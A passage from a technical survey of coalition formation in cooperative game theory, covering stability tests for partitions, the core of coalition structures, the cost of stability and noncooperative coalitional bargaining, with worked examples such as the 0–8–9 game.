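| Partition | Payoffs of players 1 to 5 | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 12 / 3 / 4 / 5 | ¾, ¼, 0, 0, 0 | The weak players regroup as 2 / 345 |
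| 1 / 2 / 345 | ⅓, ⅓, 1/9, 1/9, 1/9 | Players 1 and 3 pair up |
| 13 / 2 / 45 | ⅔, 0, ⅓, 0, 0 | Players 1 and 4 pair up |
| 14 / 2 / 3 / 5 | ¾, 0, 0, ¼, 0 | The weak players regroup as 4 / 235 |

Every player who moves gains at each step. In the four-player game, the first departure would fail because player 2 already gets ⅓ from the pair with player 1 and could get no more by standing alone between player 1 and the other two.

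When no partition passes γ or δ, some may still pass α and β, because under those tests a departing group allows for the worst. Abe gives a four-player example in which two pairs earn 5 per player. If one pair splits up, its former members get 6 each and the members of the other pair get 3 each. If everyone is alone, each gets 4. A player therefore gains 1 by leaving, as long as the other pair stays together. The two pairs fail γ and δ but pass α and β, since the other pair might also break up, and it has reason to, because its members would rather have 4 than 3. Once all four are alone, they would all gain by forming two pairs again. Passing α or β is therefore weak evidence that a partition will last, since it may mean only that the members are very cautious.

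### The pair in the 0–8–9 game

In the 0–8–9 game, the partition into a pair and a single player passes all four tests under both values. With the Aumann–Drèze value, each member of the pair gets 4, compared with 3 in the grand coalition and 0 alone. With the Owen value, each gets 4¼, compared with 3 in the grand coalition or when everyone is alone. Under both values, no other partition would give either member of the pair more. The single player would like to replace one of them, but the other would not gain. The grand coalition fails because any two players gain by leaving it.

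This stable outcome wastes the ninth unit only under the Aumann–Drèze value. The two values can also differ on which partitions pass. In the earlier game, where A and B could earn 90 as a pair and all three players could earn 120, both values give the players 45, 40 and 35 in the grand coalition. If A and B form a bloc, the Owen value gives them 55 and 50, so both gain and the grand coalition fails. The Aumann–Drèze value gives them 45 each, so B gains 5 but A gains nothing, and they do not leave together. No other group gains by leaving either, so the grand coalition passes.

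The grand coalition passes only because the rule makes A and B split their 90 equally. If they could agree on 47 for A and 43 for B, both would gain by leaving.

### When the shares are open to negotiation

The same objection, which is the main criticism of Hart and Kurz's approach, applies to the pair in the 0–8–9 game. The pair looks stable because every pair must divide its 8 equally. If players can negotiate their shares, player 3 can offer player 2 a payoff of 5 and keep 3, and both gain. All three players can then do better by forming the grand coalition, for example by giving 5⅓ to player 2, 3⅓ to player 3 and ⅓ to player 1. Since the core is empty, some coalition can gain by leaving that agreement too.

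The two-step method rules out such offers because it fixes the payoffs in every partition before any group considers leaving. Bloch (1996), in *Sequential Formation of Coalitions in Games with Externalities and Fixed Payoff Division*, calls such a list of payoffs a valuation. He traces the solution concepts for valuations to Hart and Kurz and to P. P. Shenoy, who had published a similar model four years before them.

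Fixed shares are defensible if everyone knows that partners always end up sharing equally, because player 2 then has no reason to believe player 3's offer of 5. Once the new pair has formed, player 3 could insist on 4, and player 2 would have gained nothing by changing partners. Fixed shares are realistic for law firms that divide profits equally, or for governments that hand out ministries in proportion to seats. But they rule out a binding contract that gives 5 to player 2 and 3 to player 3, and cooperative game theory normally assumes that players can sign such contracts. Hart and Kurz's tests are therefore more convincing where custom or law sets the shares than where players bargain over shares and partners at the same time.

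### Shenoy's partitions under different payoff rules

*On Coalition Formation* (Shenoy, 1979) allows any payoff rule, including rules that permit many divisions of the same total. One partition dominates another if it contains a coalition whose members can all do better there, however the players divide the payoffs in the other partition. Shenoy looks for partitions that no other partition dominates.

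His theorems give different answers for the 0–8–9 game depending on the rule.

| Divisions the rule allows in each partition | Undominated partitions |
|---|---|
| Any in which each player gets at least what they earn alone | The grand coalition |
| The Shapley value within each coalition | A pair and a single player |
| The bargaining set | A pair and a single player |
| The core | None |

A division is in the bargaining set if, whenever one member threatens to leave with outsiders, another member has an adequate counter-threat. Suppose players 1 and 2 divide 8 so that player 1 gets 5 and player 2 gets 3. Player 2 can threaten to join player 3 and split 8 equally, and player 1 cannot match that offer to player 3 and still keep 5. If players 1 and 2 get 4 each, either can match whatever the other offers player 3 while keeping 4, so the equal split is the only division of the pair's worth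 in the bargaining set.

The grand coalition succeeds in the first row because the standard for dominating it is so high. A pair would have to offer both members more than they get under every possible division of 9, including 4½ each with nothing for player 3, and no pair can do that with 8. Shenoy also examined a version in which players compare particular divisions, so an outcome consists of a partition and what each player gets. In his example, pairs earn 2 and all three players together earn 2.5, and every outcome is dominated. The same is true of the 0–8–9 game, for the reason that player 3's offer of 5 illustrates.

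In the four-player apex game, the choice of rule matters just as much. The three weak players get ⅓ each when they unite, but the rules divide the prize differently when the strong player wins.

| Rule | Strong player and one weak player | Strong player and two weak players | Winning coalitions that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann–Drèze value | ½, ½ | ⅔, ⅙, ⅙ | None |
| Shares in proportion to the Shapley value | ¾, ¼ | ⅗, ⅕, ⅕ | The three weak players |
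| Casajus value | ⅔, ⅓ | 5/9, 2/9, 2/9 | The strong player with one weak player, or the three weak players |

With the Aumann–Drèze value, the players again keep changing coalitions without settling. Players 1 and 2 share the prize equally until players 3 and 4 offer player 1 ⅔ of it. Player 2, now left out, can unite the weak players, who then get ⅓ each. Player 1 can break up that alliance by offering player 2 half the prize. For such cases Shenoy proposed a weaker prediction, the set of partitions among which the players may keep moving. Here it contains every partition with a winning coalition except the grand coalition.

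Shenoy blamed an odd property of the value. If players 1 and 2 expel player 3 from a winning coalition of three, player 1's payoff falls from ⅔ to ½, even though fewer players share the total. Inside the larger coalition, player 1 can play the two weak partners off against each other. Player 1 could still do this with weak players outside the coalition, but the value doesn't account for that. Shenoy called this the paradox of smaller coalitions and considered it a flaw. He showed that proportional shares avoid it in voting games like this one. They also change the prediction, as the table shows.

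The last row is for a rule under which some partition always survives. Casajus proved this for every game, as Magaña and Carreras mention. His value adds the same amount to the Shapley value of every member of a coalition, so all players rank the coalitions they could join by that amount and agree on which of any two is better. A surviving partition can be built by forming the coalition with the highest amount, then the best one among the remaining players, and so on. Nobody in the first coalition can gain by leaving, so later coalitions can recruit only from the players who remain.

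### When everyone prefers the grand coalition

Magaña and Carreras combine the γ test with the Aumann–Drèze value and look for conditions under which every player prefers the grand coalition. One such condition is convexity, which means that a player's marginal contribution never falls as a coalition grows. In a convex game, adding a player to a coalition never lowers the Shapley value of anyone already in it, so each player does at least as well in the grand coalition as in any smaller one.

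A high enough v(N) has the same effect in any game. Raising v(N) by 1 raises each player's Shapley value in the grand coalition by 1/n and leaves payoffs in all smaller coalitions unchanged. In a three-player game where pairs earn 8 and single players nothing, v(N) must be at least 12, as under the average-worth rule. Convexity would require at least 16, because the third player would have to add at least as much as the second, who adds 8.

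They also offer a theorem that in a strictly cohesive game, where the grand coalition earns more than any other partition, no other partition can be a solution. The theorem holds only if every player in the partition, including those left alone, must be in a favourite coalition. The 0–8–9 game is strictly cohesive, yet at the start of the same paper they present a pair and a single player as its solution. Their proof correctly shows that somebody in any other partition must get less than in the grand coalition, but in the 0–8–9 game that person is player 3, whose consent the pair does not need.

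It is also more than stability requires. In another of their examples, players 1, 2 and 3 earn 5, 1 and 0 alone. Players 1 and 2 earn 9 together, 1 and 3 earn 5, and 2 and 3 earn 4. If all three earn 10, the payoffs are as follows.

| Coalition | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 5⅚ | 3⅓ | ⅚ |
| 1 and 2 | 6½ | 2½ | – |
| 1 and 3 | 5 | – | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | – | 2½ | 1½ |

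Players 1 and 3 would each prefer to be in a pair with player 2, so Magaña and Carreras find no solution. But player 2 does best in the grand coalition and would refuse either pair. Players 1 and 3 gain nothing by leaving, together or alone, so the grand coalition passes all four of Hart and Kurz's tests.

Abe shows that the grand coalition passes all four tests if, whenever coalitions merge, each has at least one member who does not lose by it. This example meets that condition. When players 1 and 2 admit player 3, player 1 loses but player 2 gains. In the 0–8–9 game, both members of the pair lose by admitting player 3, and the grand coalition fails.

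## When the partition with the highest total is stable

Hart and Kurz's tests fix the players' payoffs in advance, so an excluded player cannot attract partners by offering them more. The core allows for such offers. Aumann and Drèze extended the core from the grand coalition to any coalition structure and proved that only partitions with the highest possible total can be stable in this sense.

### The core of a divided group

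Let x(S) be the total that the members of S receive. A division x is in the core of a coalition structure if it meets two conditions:

- Every coalition B in the structure divides exactly its own worth, so x(B) = v(B).
- No group could earn more than it receives, so x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S, including groups whose members come from several coalitions in the structure.

A structure is stable in this sense if at least one division meets both conditions. For the grand coalition, the divisions that meet both conditions make up the ordinary core. *Partition-based Stability of Coalitional Games* (2023) suggests that the core may put too much emphasis on the grand coalition.

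The transport network of Béal and colleagues illustrates the definition. In one of its two efficient partitions, player 1 works alone and gets 3, while players 2 and 3 work together. Player 2 must then get at least 2, or players 1 and 2 would leave to earn 5 together. Player 3 must also get at least 2, the amount it earns alone. Players 2 and 3 have exactly 4 to share, so the only division in the core is (3, 2, 2).

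The other efficient partition pairs players 1 and 2 and leaves player 3 alone, earning 2. Player 1 needs at least 3, and player 2 needs at least 2 because players 2 and 3 could earn 4 together. The pair earns 5, so the division is again (3, 2, 2). Players 1 and 3 therefore each get the same core payoff in both partitions, whereas under the Aumann–Drèze value they preferred different ones.

### Why a stable partition has the highest total

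This is an instance of Aumann and Drèze's Theorem 10. If a coalition structure has a nonempty core, the structure is efficient, and its core is the same as the core of the superadditive cover v̂, the game in which each group earns the highest total that any partition of its members could earn.

To see why, suppose x is in the core of some structure, and divide any group S into parts. Each part receives at least its worth, so S receives at least their combined worth. This is true for every way to divide S, so x(S) ≥ v̂(S). In particular, all the players together receive at least v̂(N). But they receive exactly what the structure earns, and no structure earns more than v̂(N), so the structure must earn v̂(N) and x must be in the core of the cover.

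Conversely, if a structure is efficient, every division in the core of the cover is also in the core of the structure. Such a division gives each coalition in the structure at least its worth. The payments add up to the coalitions' combined worth, so no coalition in the structure can receive more than its worth.

By the theorem, a partition that earns a higher total than the grand coalition may be stable, but one that earns a lower total never is, even if it gives the members of one coalition more. This is because some coalition in a partition with a higher total receives less than it could earn. When a pair forms in the 0–8–9 game, for example, the three players receive 8 in total, but the grand coalition could earn 9.

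An efficient structure need not be stable. The grand coalition is efficient in the 0–8–9 game, but the game's core is empty. The lecture notes *Characterization of games with non-empty core and games with coalition structures* state that a structure is stable if and only if it is efficient and the superadditive cover has a non-empty core. The second condition depends only on the game, not on the partition, so either all efficient partitions of a game are stable or none are.

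### The leftover player

For symmetric players, the condition holds exactly when the players can be divided into coalitions that all have the highest average worth per player, a. Suppose coalitions of size t have this average. For stability, every group of t players must receive at least ta. Each player belongs to the same number of these groups, so the n players must receive at least na in total. A partition earns na only if every coalition in it has an average worth of a. If such a partition exists, paying everyone a makes it stable, because any s players then receive sa, which is at least v(s).

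A stable partition therefore exists exactly when all the players can be divided into coalitions with the highest average worth per player. In the pairs game, that average is 2, and only pairs reach it. Four players form two pairs and get 2 each. Any three of them receive 6 in total but would earn only 5 as one coalition, and all four receive 8 but would earn only 6.

Five players would need a total of 10 for a stable outcome, but the most they can earn is 9. Suppose they form two pairs and the fifth player earns 1 alone. The fifth player can offer 2½ to a member of either pair and keep 1½ of the 4 they would earn together. Both gain, and the deserted partner is then alone and can make the same offer to somebody else. A pair and a trio also earn 9, but the trio has only 5 to share, so two of its members can do better as a pair.

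The problem would disappear if a trio earned 6 instead of 5, because trios would then also average 2 per player, and five players could form a pair and a trio. In the original game, the problem persists for every odd number of players. With 101 players, the best partition earns 201 and a stable one would need 202. The core is empty even though the shortfall is only half a percent, because a group can object to a partition whenever its members would gain by leaving, however small the gain.

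### Equal pay across coalitions

The core also links payoffs across coalitions. Two symmetric players in different coalitions must receive the same payoff (Aumann and Drèze, Theorem 9). The lecture notes *Characterization of games with non-empty core and games with coalition structures* give a short proof. Suppose player i belongs to coalition C and player j does not. Replacing i with j would create a group that earns as much as C. Its members must already receive at least as much in total as C's members do, or they would leave to form it. The two groups differ only in i and j, so j gets at least as much as i. Reversing the roles shows that i gets at least as much as j.

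This argument does not apply to two members of the same coalition, because neither can take the other's place. If two players earn nothing alone and 1 together, the core contains every split, including 1 and 0. The Aumann–Drèze value, by contrast, pays symmetric players in the same coalition equally but may pay symmetric players in different coalitions unequally.

In the core, the two game theorists who add 100 and 60 at their universities must therefore earn the same salary. If a third university has no game theorist but one would add 40 there, that salary must be between 40 and 60. If one would add 70 there instead, no salary could be both at least 70 and at most 60. The partition would also be inefficient, since moving the game theorist from the second university to the third would raise the total by 10.

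### The cost of stability

When the core is empty, an outsider can make a chosen coalition structure stable by offering the players a subsidy that they receive only if they stay in it. *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* (Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues, 2009) defines the cost of stability as the smallest such subsidy.

The subsidy a structure needs, called its cost of stability, is the lowest total pay that gives every group at least its worth, minus what the structure earns. Finding that lowest total pay is a linear programming problem, and the answer depends only on the groups' worths, not on which structure the outsider has chosen. Structures that earn the same total therefore need the same subsidy, and Bachrach and colleagues conclude that those with the highest total need the smallest.

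For n symmetric players, the lowest sufficient pay is na, by the argument used for the leftover player. The cost of stability is therefore

n × (highest average worth) − (total worth of the structure).

| Game | Structure | Pay needed | Structure earns | Subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–8–9 game | Grand coalition | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| 0–8–9 game | A pair and a single player | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Three-player majority game | Grand coalition | 1½ | 1 | ½ |
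| Three-player majority game | A pair and a single player | 1½ | 1 | ½ |
| Pairs game, four players | Two pairs | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Pairs game, four players | Grand coalition | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Pairs game, five players | Two pairs and a single player | 10 | 9 | 1 |

To keep the pair together in the 0–8–9 game, the outsider should give all of the 4 to player 3, the excluded player. Everyone then has 4, and player 3 has no reason to undercut anybody. If the outsider paid only the pair, player 3 would still have nothing and would join a new pair for any small share of its 8. Each member of the original pair would then need 8 to stay, and the subsidy would double to 8. Bachrach and colleagues make this point with the majority game, where stabilizing a pair costs ½ if the outsider may pay the third player and 1 otherwise.

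A subsidy of 3 for the grand coalition raises output by only one unit, from the 8 that the pair would have earned without it to 9. The subsidy itself is a transfer and wastes nothing, but the policy lowers the total if raising each unit of money destroys more than a third of a unit elsewhere, for example through taxes that discourage work. If players 1 and 2 can sign the penalty contract that protects their deal from player 3, they can secure the ninth unit without a subsidy.

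### How large the subsidy can get

The subsidy needed to keep the grand coalition together is at least the amount that the coalition wastes, v̂(N) − v(N). *Cooperative Integer Programming Games* (2026), a study of players who pool resources, describes two players who can each earn 1 with a unit of some item but may use only one unit if they merge. They earn 2 apart and 1 together, so a subsidy of 1 would keep them together. In the majority game, the grand coalition wastes nothing but still needs a subsidy of ½.

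Bachrach and colleagues also show that the subsidy never exceeds n times the highest worth of any coalition. It can come close to this limit. If every coalition, even a single player, is worth 1, each player must receive 1, and the grand coalition needs a subsidy of n − 1.

The limit is lower in superadditive games, where the subsidy is at most (√n − 1) × v(N). This can still be several times what the players earn. For example, seven players can be arranged into seven trios so that any two trios share exactly one player and each player belongs to three trios. Suppose a coalition earns 1 if it contains a whole trio and 0 otherwise. Because any two trios overlap, two separate coalitions can never both earn 1, so the game is superadditive. Each trio must receive at least 1, and adding up the seven trios counts every player three times, so the players need 7/3 in total. The grand coalition earns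 only 1, so the subsidy is 4/3. Bachrach and colleagues use larger arrangements of this kind to show that the square root in the limit is unavoidable.

If the players are symmetric as well, the subsidy is always less than v(N). Suppose the n players can form at most k separate coalitions of size s. By superadditivity, v(s) is at most v(N)/k. Since n/s is less than k + 1, the total pay needed to satisfy coalitions of this size, n × v(s)/s, is less than (k + 1)/k times v(N), which is at most 2v(N). The subsidy is the part of this pay above v(N), so it is less than v(N). The paper's theorem gives 2v(N) as the limit on the subsidy, but its proof shows that this is the limit on total pay. A majority game with 101 players and v(N) = 1 comes close to the limit. Any 51 players can win, so the pay needed is 101/51, or about 1.98, and the subsidy is about 0.98.

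All these results assume that any group can leave together. *Coalition Games on Interaction Graphs* (Bousquet, Li and Vetta, 2015) studies players in a network, where a group can act together only if its members can communicate without going through outsiders. Suppose the players in the 0–8–9 game stand in a line with player 2 in the middle, so that players 1 and 3 cannot form a pair. The division (1, 7, 1) is then in the core, because each pair that can still form already receives the 8 it could earn by leaving. Removing the link between players 1 and 3 therefore reduces the subsidy from 3 to 0, but it leaves pay very unequal.

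More generally, a superadditive game always has a non-empty core if the network has no loops. For other networks, Reshef Meir and co-authors showed that the total pay needed for stability is at most (k + 1)v(N), where k is the network's treewidth, a measure of how far it is from a tree. Bousquet and colleagues found a limit that is never higher. For a tree, their limit is v(N), exactly the amount needed, while the treewidth limit is 2v(N).

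The subsidy also measures how much loyalty a coalition would need to survive without one. Besson Niebles, Bouveret and colleagues (2025) prove in *Approximate Stability of Subadditive Games and Traveling Salesman Games* that, when the core is empty, the cost of stability is n times the smallest gain per person that players must be willing to forgo. Their theorem is about sharing costs, but the argument also works for gains. In the 0–8–9 game, if the three players get 3 each, any two could gain 1 each by leaving together, so the subsidy is 3 × 1 = 3.

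Their application is an association of farmers who share a vehicle that collects their produce and takes it to a client. A group of farmers would leave if its own route cost less than its members pay. An earlier result by Alejandro Toriello and Nelson Uhan implies that a subsidy of a third of the route's cost is always enough. Besson Niebles and colleagues give a simpler argument that half is enough. The farmers pay only for the cheapest set of roads that connects the farms and the client. They can always divide this cost so that no group pays more than the cost of the cheapest roads connecting its own members. Those roads cost no more than the group's own route. A vehicle that travels along each road in the full set twice visits every farm, so the best route costs at most twice what the farmers pay, and the subsidy is at most half the route's cost.

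The farmers worried mainly that they might pay more than they would alone, and that some members cost the association more than they contributed. Checking only these two complaints makes the exact subsidy much easier to calculate. For 20 farmers, once the individual complaints have been allowed for, the calculation requires the costs of at most 21 routes, compared with more than a million for the full core.

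### Stability in weighted voting games

In a weighted voting game, the grand coalition has a non-empty core only if some player has a veto, meaning that no coalition can win without that player. Elkind and colleagues show that other structures can be stable even when no player has a veto. In their game with weights of 1, 1 and 2 and a quota of 2, the payoffs (½, ½, 1) are in the core when the two light players form one coalition and the heavy player stands alone. This is stable because the heavy player already has the full prize and the light players earn nothing if they separate.

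When the quota is more than half of the total weight, as in most parliaments, only one coalition can win, and a stable structure exists only if some player has a veto. A bare majority passed Hart and Kurz's tests in small voting games, but without a veto player it is unstable here because a losing player can always offer a winner a better deal.

With lower quotas, stability again depends on whether anyone is left over. If the players can split into coalitions whose weights all equal the quota exactly, giving each player their weight divided by the quota is stable, because any winning coalition has at least the quota in weight and so already receives at least 1. Five players of weight 1 with a quota of 2 cannot split this way. They can complete two tasks, for a total payoff of 2, but a stable division would require 2½, so no structure is stable.

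It can be hard to determine whether a stable structure exists. Suppose the weights add up to twice the quota and no single weight exceeds the quota. If the players can split into two coalitions of equal weight, both win and the structure is stable. If they cannot, at most one coalition wins. Since nobody has a veto, the others could win without some player who receives part of the payoff, so no structure is stable. A stable structure therefore exists exactly when the weights can be split into two groups with equal sums, and deciding whether they can is an NP-complete problem. Checking whether the grand coalition is stable only requires testing, for each player, whether the others could win without that player.

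An outsider can avoid some of this difficulty by overpaying. Bachrach and colleagues prove that paying each player their weight divided by the quota, up to a maximum of 1, always prevents departures and requires at most twice the smallest total payment that would do so. The rule comes close to this limit when two players each have weight 0.99 and the quota is 1. It pays them 1.98 in total, although 1 would be enough because neither can win alone.

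Stabilizing one coalition while ignoring the rest is risky. Suppose five players have weights of 8, 8, 9, 9 and 1, and the quota is 10. Players 1 and 2 form a pair, and so do players 3 and 4. Each of the four gets ½, and player 5 gets nothing. At first, neither member of the first pair can gain by leaving. But player 4 can leave to join player 5, and player 3, now alone, can then offer player 1 a payoff of 0.9 to leave player 2. Paying player 5 a subsidy of ½ would prevent both moves.

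### Payments between coalitions

Airiau and Sen let players share the efficient structure's total regardless of which coalition earned it, and look for a division that works even when the core is empty. In the efficient structure of their five-player game, player 1 earns 4 alone, players 2 and 3 earn 8 together, and players 4 and 5 earn 10 together, for a total of 22. The core is empty because player 1 and any one partner could earn 10½ together. Players 1, 2 and 3 must receive at least 14½ in total so that no two of them would gain by leaving as a pair. Players 4 and 5 need another 10, so a division in the core would take at least 24½, more than the 22 available.

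Airiau and Sen define a player's strength as the most that any coalition containing the player could gain by leaving. If each coalition shares equally, player 1 has a strength of 2½, since players 1 and 2 together receive 8 but could earn 10½. Player 4 has a strength of 1½. Weaker players then pay stronger ones until all strengths are equal, except that nobody has to accept less than they could earn alone. Airiau and Sen prove that the payoffs can always be divided this way.

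One example is (6, 3½, 3½, 4½, 4½), where every player belongs to a pair that could gain 1 by leaving. The division (4, 4½, 4½, 4½, 4½) also qualifies, because every strength is 2, but it gives player 1 no more than they earn alone. The rule therefore does not guarantee the compensation that motivated it.

Payments between coalitions can never make an unstable partition stable, because Theorem 10 shows that in the core of the superadditive cover, every coalition in an efficient structure receives exactly what it earns. But payments can reduce the gain from leaving. In the five-player pairs game, if coalitions keep their own earnings, two players can always gain at least ⅓ each by leaving together. If all five share the 9 equally, two players who leave gain only 0.2 each. With 101 players, equal sharing reduces this gain to about 0.01, while without payments it is still at least ⅓. With equal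 sharing, a small cost of changing partners would then be enough to hold the partition together, provided that someone can make the pairs pay the leftover player.

### Cooperation without communication

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, considers agents who cannot sign contracts, pay one another or communicate. They live in parts of a vast universe that have no effect on each other and have different goals, some of which concern what happens elsewhere. All of them might gain if each pursued a mixture of everyone's goals. Nobody can enforce this, but an agent who reasons much like the others can treat its own decision to cooperate as evidence that they will too.

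Treutlein asks whether such agents would cooperate with everyone or only with a subset. In one example, each of three players can produce 3 for themselves. Player 1 can instead produce 2½ each for players 1 and 2, or 2 each for all three players, and so can player 2. Player 3 can produce at most ½ for each of the others. If players 1 and 2 cooperate only with each other, they get 5 each and player 3 gets 3.

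The Nash bargaining solution, a standard way to choose a compromise among all three players, maximizes the product of their gains over what they would get without an agreement. Here it gives 4⅓ each to players 1 and 2 and 5⅔ to player 3. Players 1 and 2 would do better without player 3, who gains a great deal from the agreement but contributes little. Each payoff measures how well a player's own goals are met, so adding the payoffs, as one could with money, would not show whether leaving player 3 out is wasteful.

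In this example, the compromise (5, 5, 3) is stable. Treutlein proves that a stable compromise always exists if each player's payoff is the sum of separate contributions from all the players, and if those outside a coalition may choose the compromise among themselves that is worst for the coalition but may not make threats. Even when a stable compromise exists, the agents still have to work out which compromise to choose. If cooperation with everyone is unstable, each agent must also work out which subset the others will settle on, without discussing it with them.

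The result also depends on what players expect to get without an agreement. In another example, players 1 and 2 each produce 5 for themselves and 5 for player 3 when they pursue their own goals. Player 3 produces another 5 for themselves, so the payoffs are (5, 5, 15). Players 1 and 2 can get 8 each by compromising with each other, but player 3 then gets only 5. A compromise among all three could give (6, 6, 17), which is better for everyone than no cooperation, but players 1 and 2 would reject it because they can get 8 each as a pair. If player 3 can always count on 15, no outcome is stable, because players 1 and 2 cannot get 8 each while player 3 gets 15. Treutlein suggests assuming instead that the other players may compromise with each other. Player 3 can then count on only 5, and (8, 8, 5) is stable.

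## Offers, rejections and renegotiation

The core depends only on what each group could earn, so it leaves out the negotiation. Somebody has to make the first offer, and a player who refuses it may or may not get to make the next one. Models of coalitional bargaining specify these rules and are used to work out what players who look ahead would offer and accept. They can also be used to check Aumann and Drèze's claim that two players at lunch should not risk inviting the third.

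### Whoever refuses proposes next

*A Noncooperative Theory of Coalitional Bargaining* (Chatterjee, Dutta and colleagues, 1993) studies a model whose rules are described in *Binding Agreements II* (Ray, 2006). A player proposes a coalition to join and a division of its worth. The other members of that coalition respond in a fixed order. If they all accept, the coalition collects its worth and leaves for good, and the remaining players carry on. If someone refuses, a round passes, and the first player to refuse makes the next proposal.

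A payoff that arrives one round later is worth only a fraction δ of the same payoff now. This discount factor lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 for patient players. It can also stand for the chance that talks continue after a refusal.

When three or more players can react to everything that has happened so far, a great many outcomes are possible. The results below are for stationary equilibria, in which offers and answers depend only on who is still bargaining, which agreements are in force and what the current offer is. This is a strong restriction, and most of the precise predictions rely on it.

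In the 0–8–9 game, let x be the proposer's payoff. A player who refuses an offer becomes the proposer one round later, so refusing is worth δx, and nobody accepts less than that. If proposers choose pairs, then x = 8 − δx, which gives

x = 8/(1 + δ).

If the proposer chooses all three players, they must give the other two δx each, so x = 9 − 2δx and the proposer gets 9/(1 + 2δ). The proposer does better with a pair when δ is above 1/7.

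| δ | Proposer in a pair | Partner | Proposer with all three | Each of the others | Proposer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.27 | 0.73 | 7.50 | 0.75 | All three |
| 1/7 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 1 | Either |
| 0.5 | 5.33 | 2.67 | 4.50 | 2.25 | A pair |
| 0.9 | 4.21 | 3.79 | 3.21 | 2.89 | A pair |
| Almost 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | A pair |

The third player adds 1 to the worth of a pair, and the proposer must give that player δx to get their consent. At δ = 1/7 this share is exactly 1. Very impatient players accept almost anything, so the proposer keeps nearly the whole worth and wants it to be as large as possible. Patient players can hold out for more, and the third player's share then exceeds the 1 that player adds. Patience therefore makes exclusion more likely in this game. A discount factor of 1/7 is extremely low, since it would mean that talks collapse after six refusals out of seven.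 In most real negotiations δ would be far higher, and the model predicts a pair.

Proposers must be more patient to exclude a more productive player. If all three players together could earn 11.9 instead of 9, proposers would choose a pair only if δ were above about 0.95. If the three could earn 12 or more, proposers would never choose a pair, however patient they were.

The model also explains the refusal that Aumann and Drèze feared. If player 1 offers player 3 a payoff of ½ in a three-way deal, player 3 can refuse, become the next proposer and get about 4 by forming a pair. Patient players would therefore always refuse the ½, and player 1 would lose the role of proposer.

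### The condition on average worth

These results extend to players who are not symmetric. Suppose that the grand coalition forms at once, whoever proposes first. Then all players have the same prospects after a refusal, even if some contribute more than others, so patient players accept no less than about v(N)/n. A proposer who invites only the members of S avoids giving v(N)/n to each player left out, but has v(N) − v(S) less to divide. The proposer gains from this if v(S)/s is greater than v(N)/n.

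Patient players can form the grand coalition immediately, whoever proposes first, only if no smaller coalition has a higher average worth. Chatterjee and colleagues also proved the converse for their protocol. The condition matches the average-worth rule for equal splitting, but here the shares are equal because players can refuse offers. Ray and Vohra proved that the condition remains necessary if the player who refuses has any fixed positive chance of proposing next. Whether it is also sufficient under all those protocols is an open question.

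The condition is stricter than a non-empty core, because it requires the equal division to be in the core. In the game where A and B earn 90 together, A and C 80, B and C 70 and all three 120, the core contains (50, 40, 30). But the equal division gives each player 40, while A and B can average 45 as a pair. When the players are patient, A and B each hold out for about 45. If either proposes first, they form a pair and the total is 90, so 30 is wasted. If C proposes first, C can keep 30 by inviting both or 35 by inviting only A, so C invites only A, the total is 80 and 40 is wasted.

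Some proposers even prefer to make an offer that nobody will accept. In Ray's example, player 1 can earn 50 with any one of players 2, 3 and 4, any two of those three can earn 100, and no other coalition earns anything. Players 2, 3 and 4 each hold out for about 50, which would leave player 1 with nothing. Player 1 therefore makes an offer that will be rejected and lets two of the others pair up. Player 1 can then split 50 with the one player left. The four players still earn the highest possible total of 150, but one round late. Ray considers the delay partly an artefact of the rules, since player 1 cannot pass the turn to somebody else.

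### Drawing the proposer at random

*A Noncooperative Coalitional Bargaining Game with Random Proposers* (Okada, 1996) uses a different rule. Every round begins by drawing a proposer at random, so a player who refuses an offer no longer automatically makes the next one. For patient players, the condition for forming the grand coalition at once is the same, but the split within a smaller coalition changes. In the 0–8–9 game, each player expects a third of 8 from a new round, so a partner accepts about 2⅔ and the proposer keeps about 5⅓. When the player who refuses proposes next, each of the two members gets about 4.

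Randomly chosen proposers also must be more patient before they exclude anyone. They all propose the grand coalition if δ is at most 1/3 and a pair if δ is at least 3/8. Between these values, they sometimes propose one and sometimes the other.

Ray and Vohra place the two protocols in a single model, as does Kawamori (2006) in *Noncooperative Coalitional Bargaining with Generalized Selection of Proposers*. In Ray and Vohra's version, a player who refuses an offer has a chance μ of proposing next. The grand coalition is then no longer certain in the 0–8–9 game once δ exceeds 1/(1 + 6μ). This threshold is 5/8 for μ = 1/10, 1/3 for μ = 1/3 and 1/7 for μ = 1, so exclusion begins at a lower δ when a refusing player is more likely to propose next.

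Other rules can prevent the waste. If only one player may ever make offers, that player takes all 9. Ray and Vohra also describe protocols that lead to the Shapley value and the full total, but these do not let proposers choose their coalition freely. One of them, by Hart and Mas-Colell, requires every offer to include all the players still present, so it cannot explain why two people would keep a third out.

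### Admitting the third player later

All these calculations assume that a pair leaves permanently. This is hard to defend in the 0–8–9 game. After players 1 and 2 sign a contract for 8, they can still invite player 3 to join them and gain a ninth unit. Player 3 can no longer lure one of them away, because both must consent to any change in the contract. The three should therefore be able to share the ninth unit.

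*The Efficiency Principle in Non-Cooperative Coalitional Bargaining* (Okada, 2000) added renegotiation to the model with random proposers. An agreement stays in force until its members and the newcomers all accept a larger one. Once a pair has formed, the three players bargain only over the extra unit. All three must agree, so patient players each expect about ⅓ of it. The table shows patient players' payoffs with and without renegotiation.

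| Rules | Proposer | Partner | Third player | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final agreements, refuser proposes next | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Final agreements, random proposer | 5⅓ | 2⅔ | 0 | 8 |
| Renegotiation, refuser proposes next | 4⅓ | 4⅓ | ⅓ | 9 |
| Renegotiation, random proposer | 5⅔ | 3 | ⅓ | 9 |

Both members of the pair keep their own turn to speak, so the third player gets ⅓, less than the ½ it would get under the Owen value, which divides the total as (4¼, 4¼, ½). Renegotiation restores the full total under either protocol, which seriously weakens Maschler's argument as an explanation of permanent waste.

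Renegotiation gives proposers a new reason to begin with a pair, and it does not restore equality. Suppose a pair earns a, all three players together earn b, and proposers are chosen at random. A partner expects b/3 overall and knows that (b − a)/3 of it will come from renegotiation, so the partner accepts a/3 when the pair forms. The proposer keeps 2a/3 and later receives (b − a)/3 as well, for a total of (a + b)/3. Inviting everyone at once would give the proposer only b/3, so starting with a pair earns the proposer an extra a/3, however much the third player adds.

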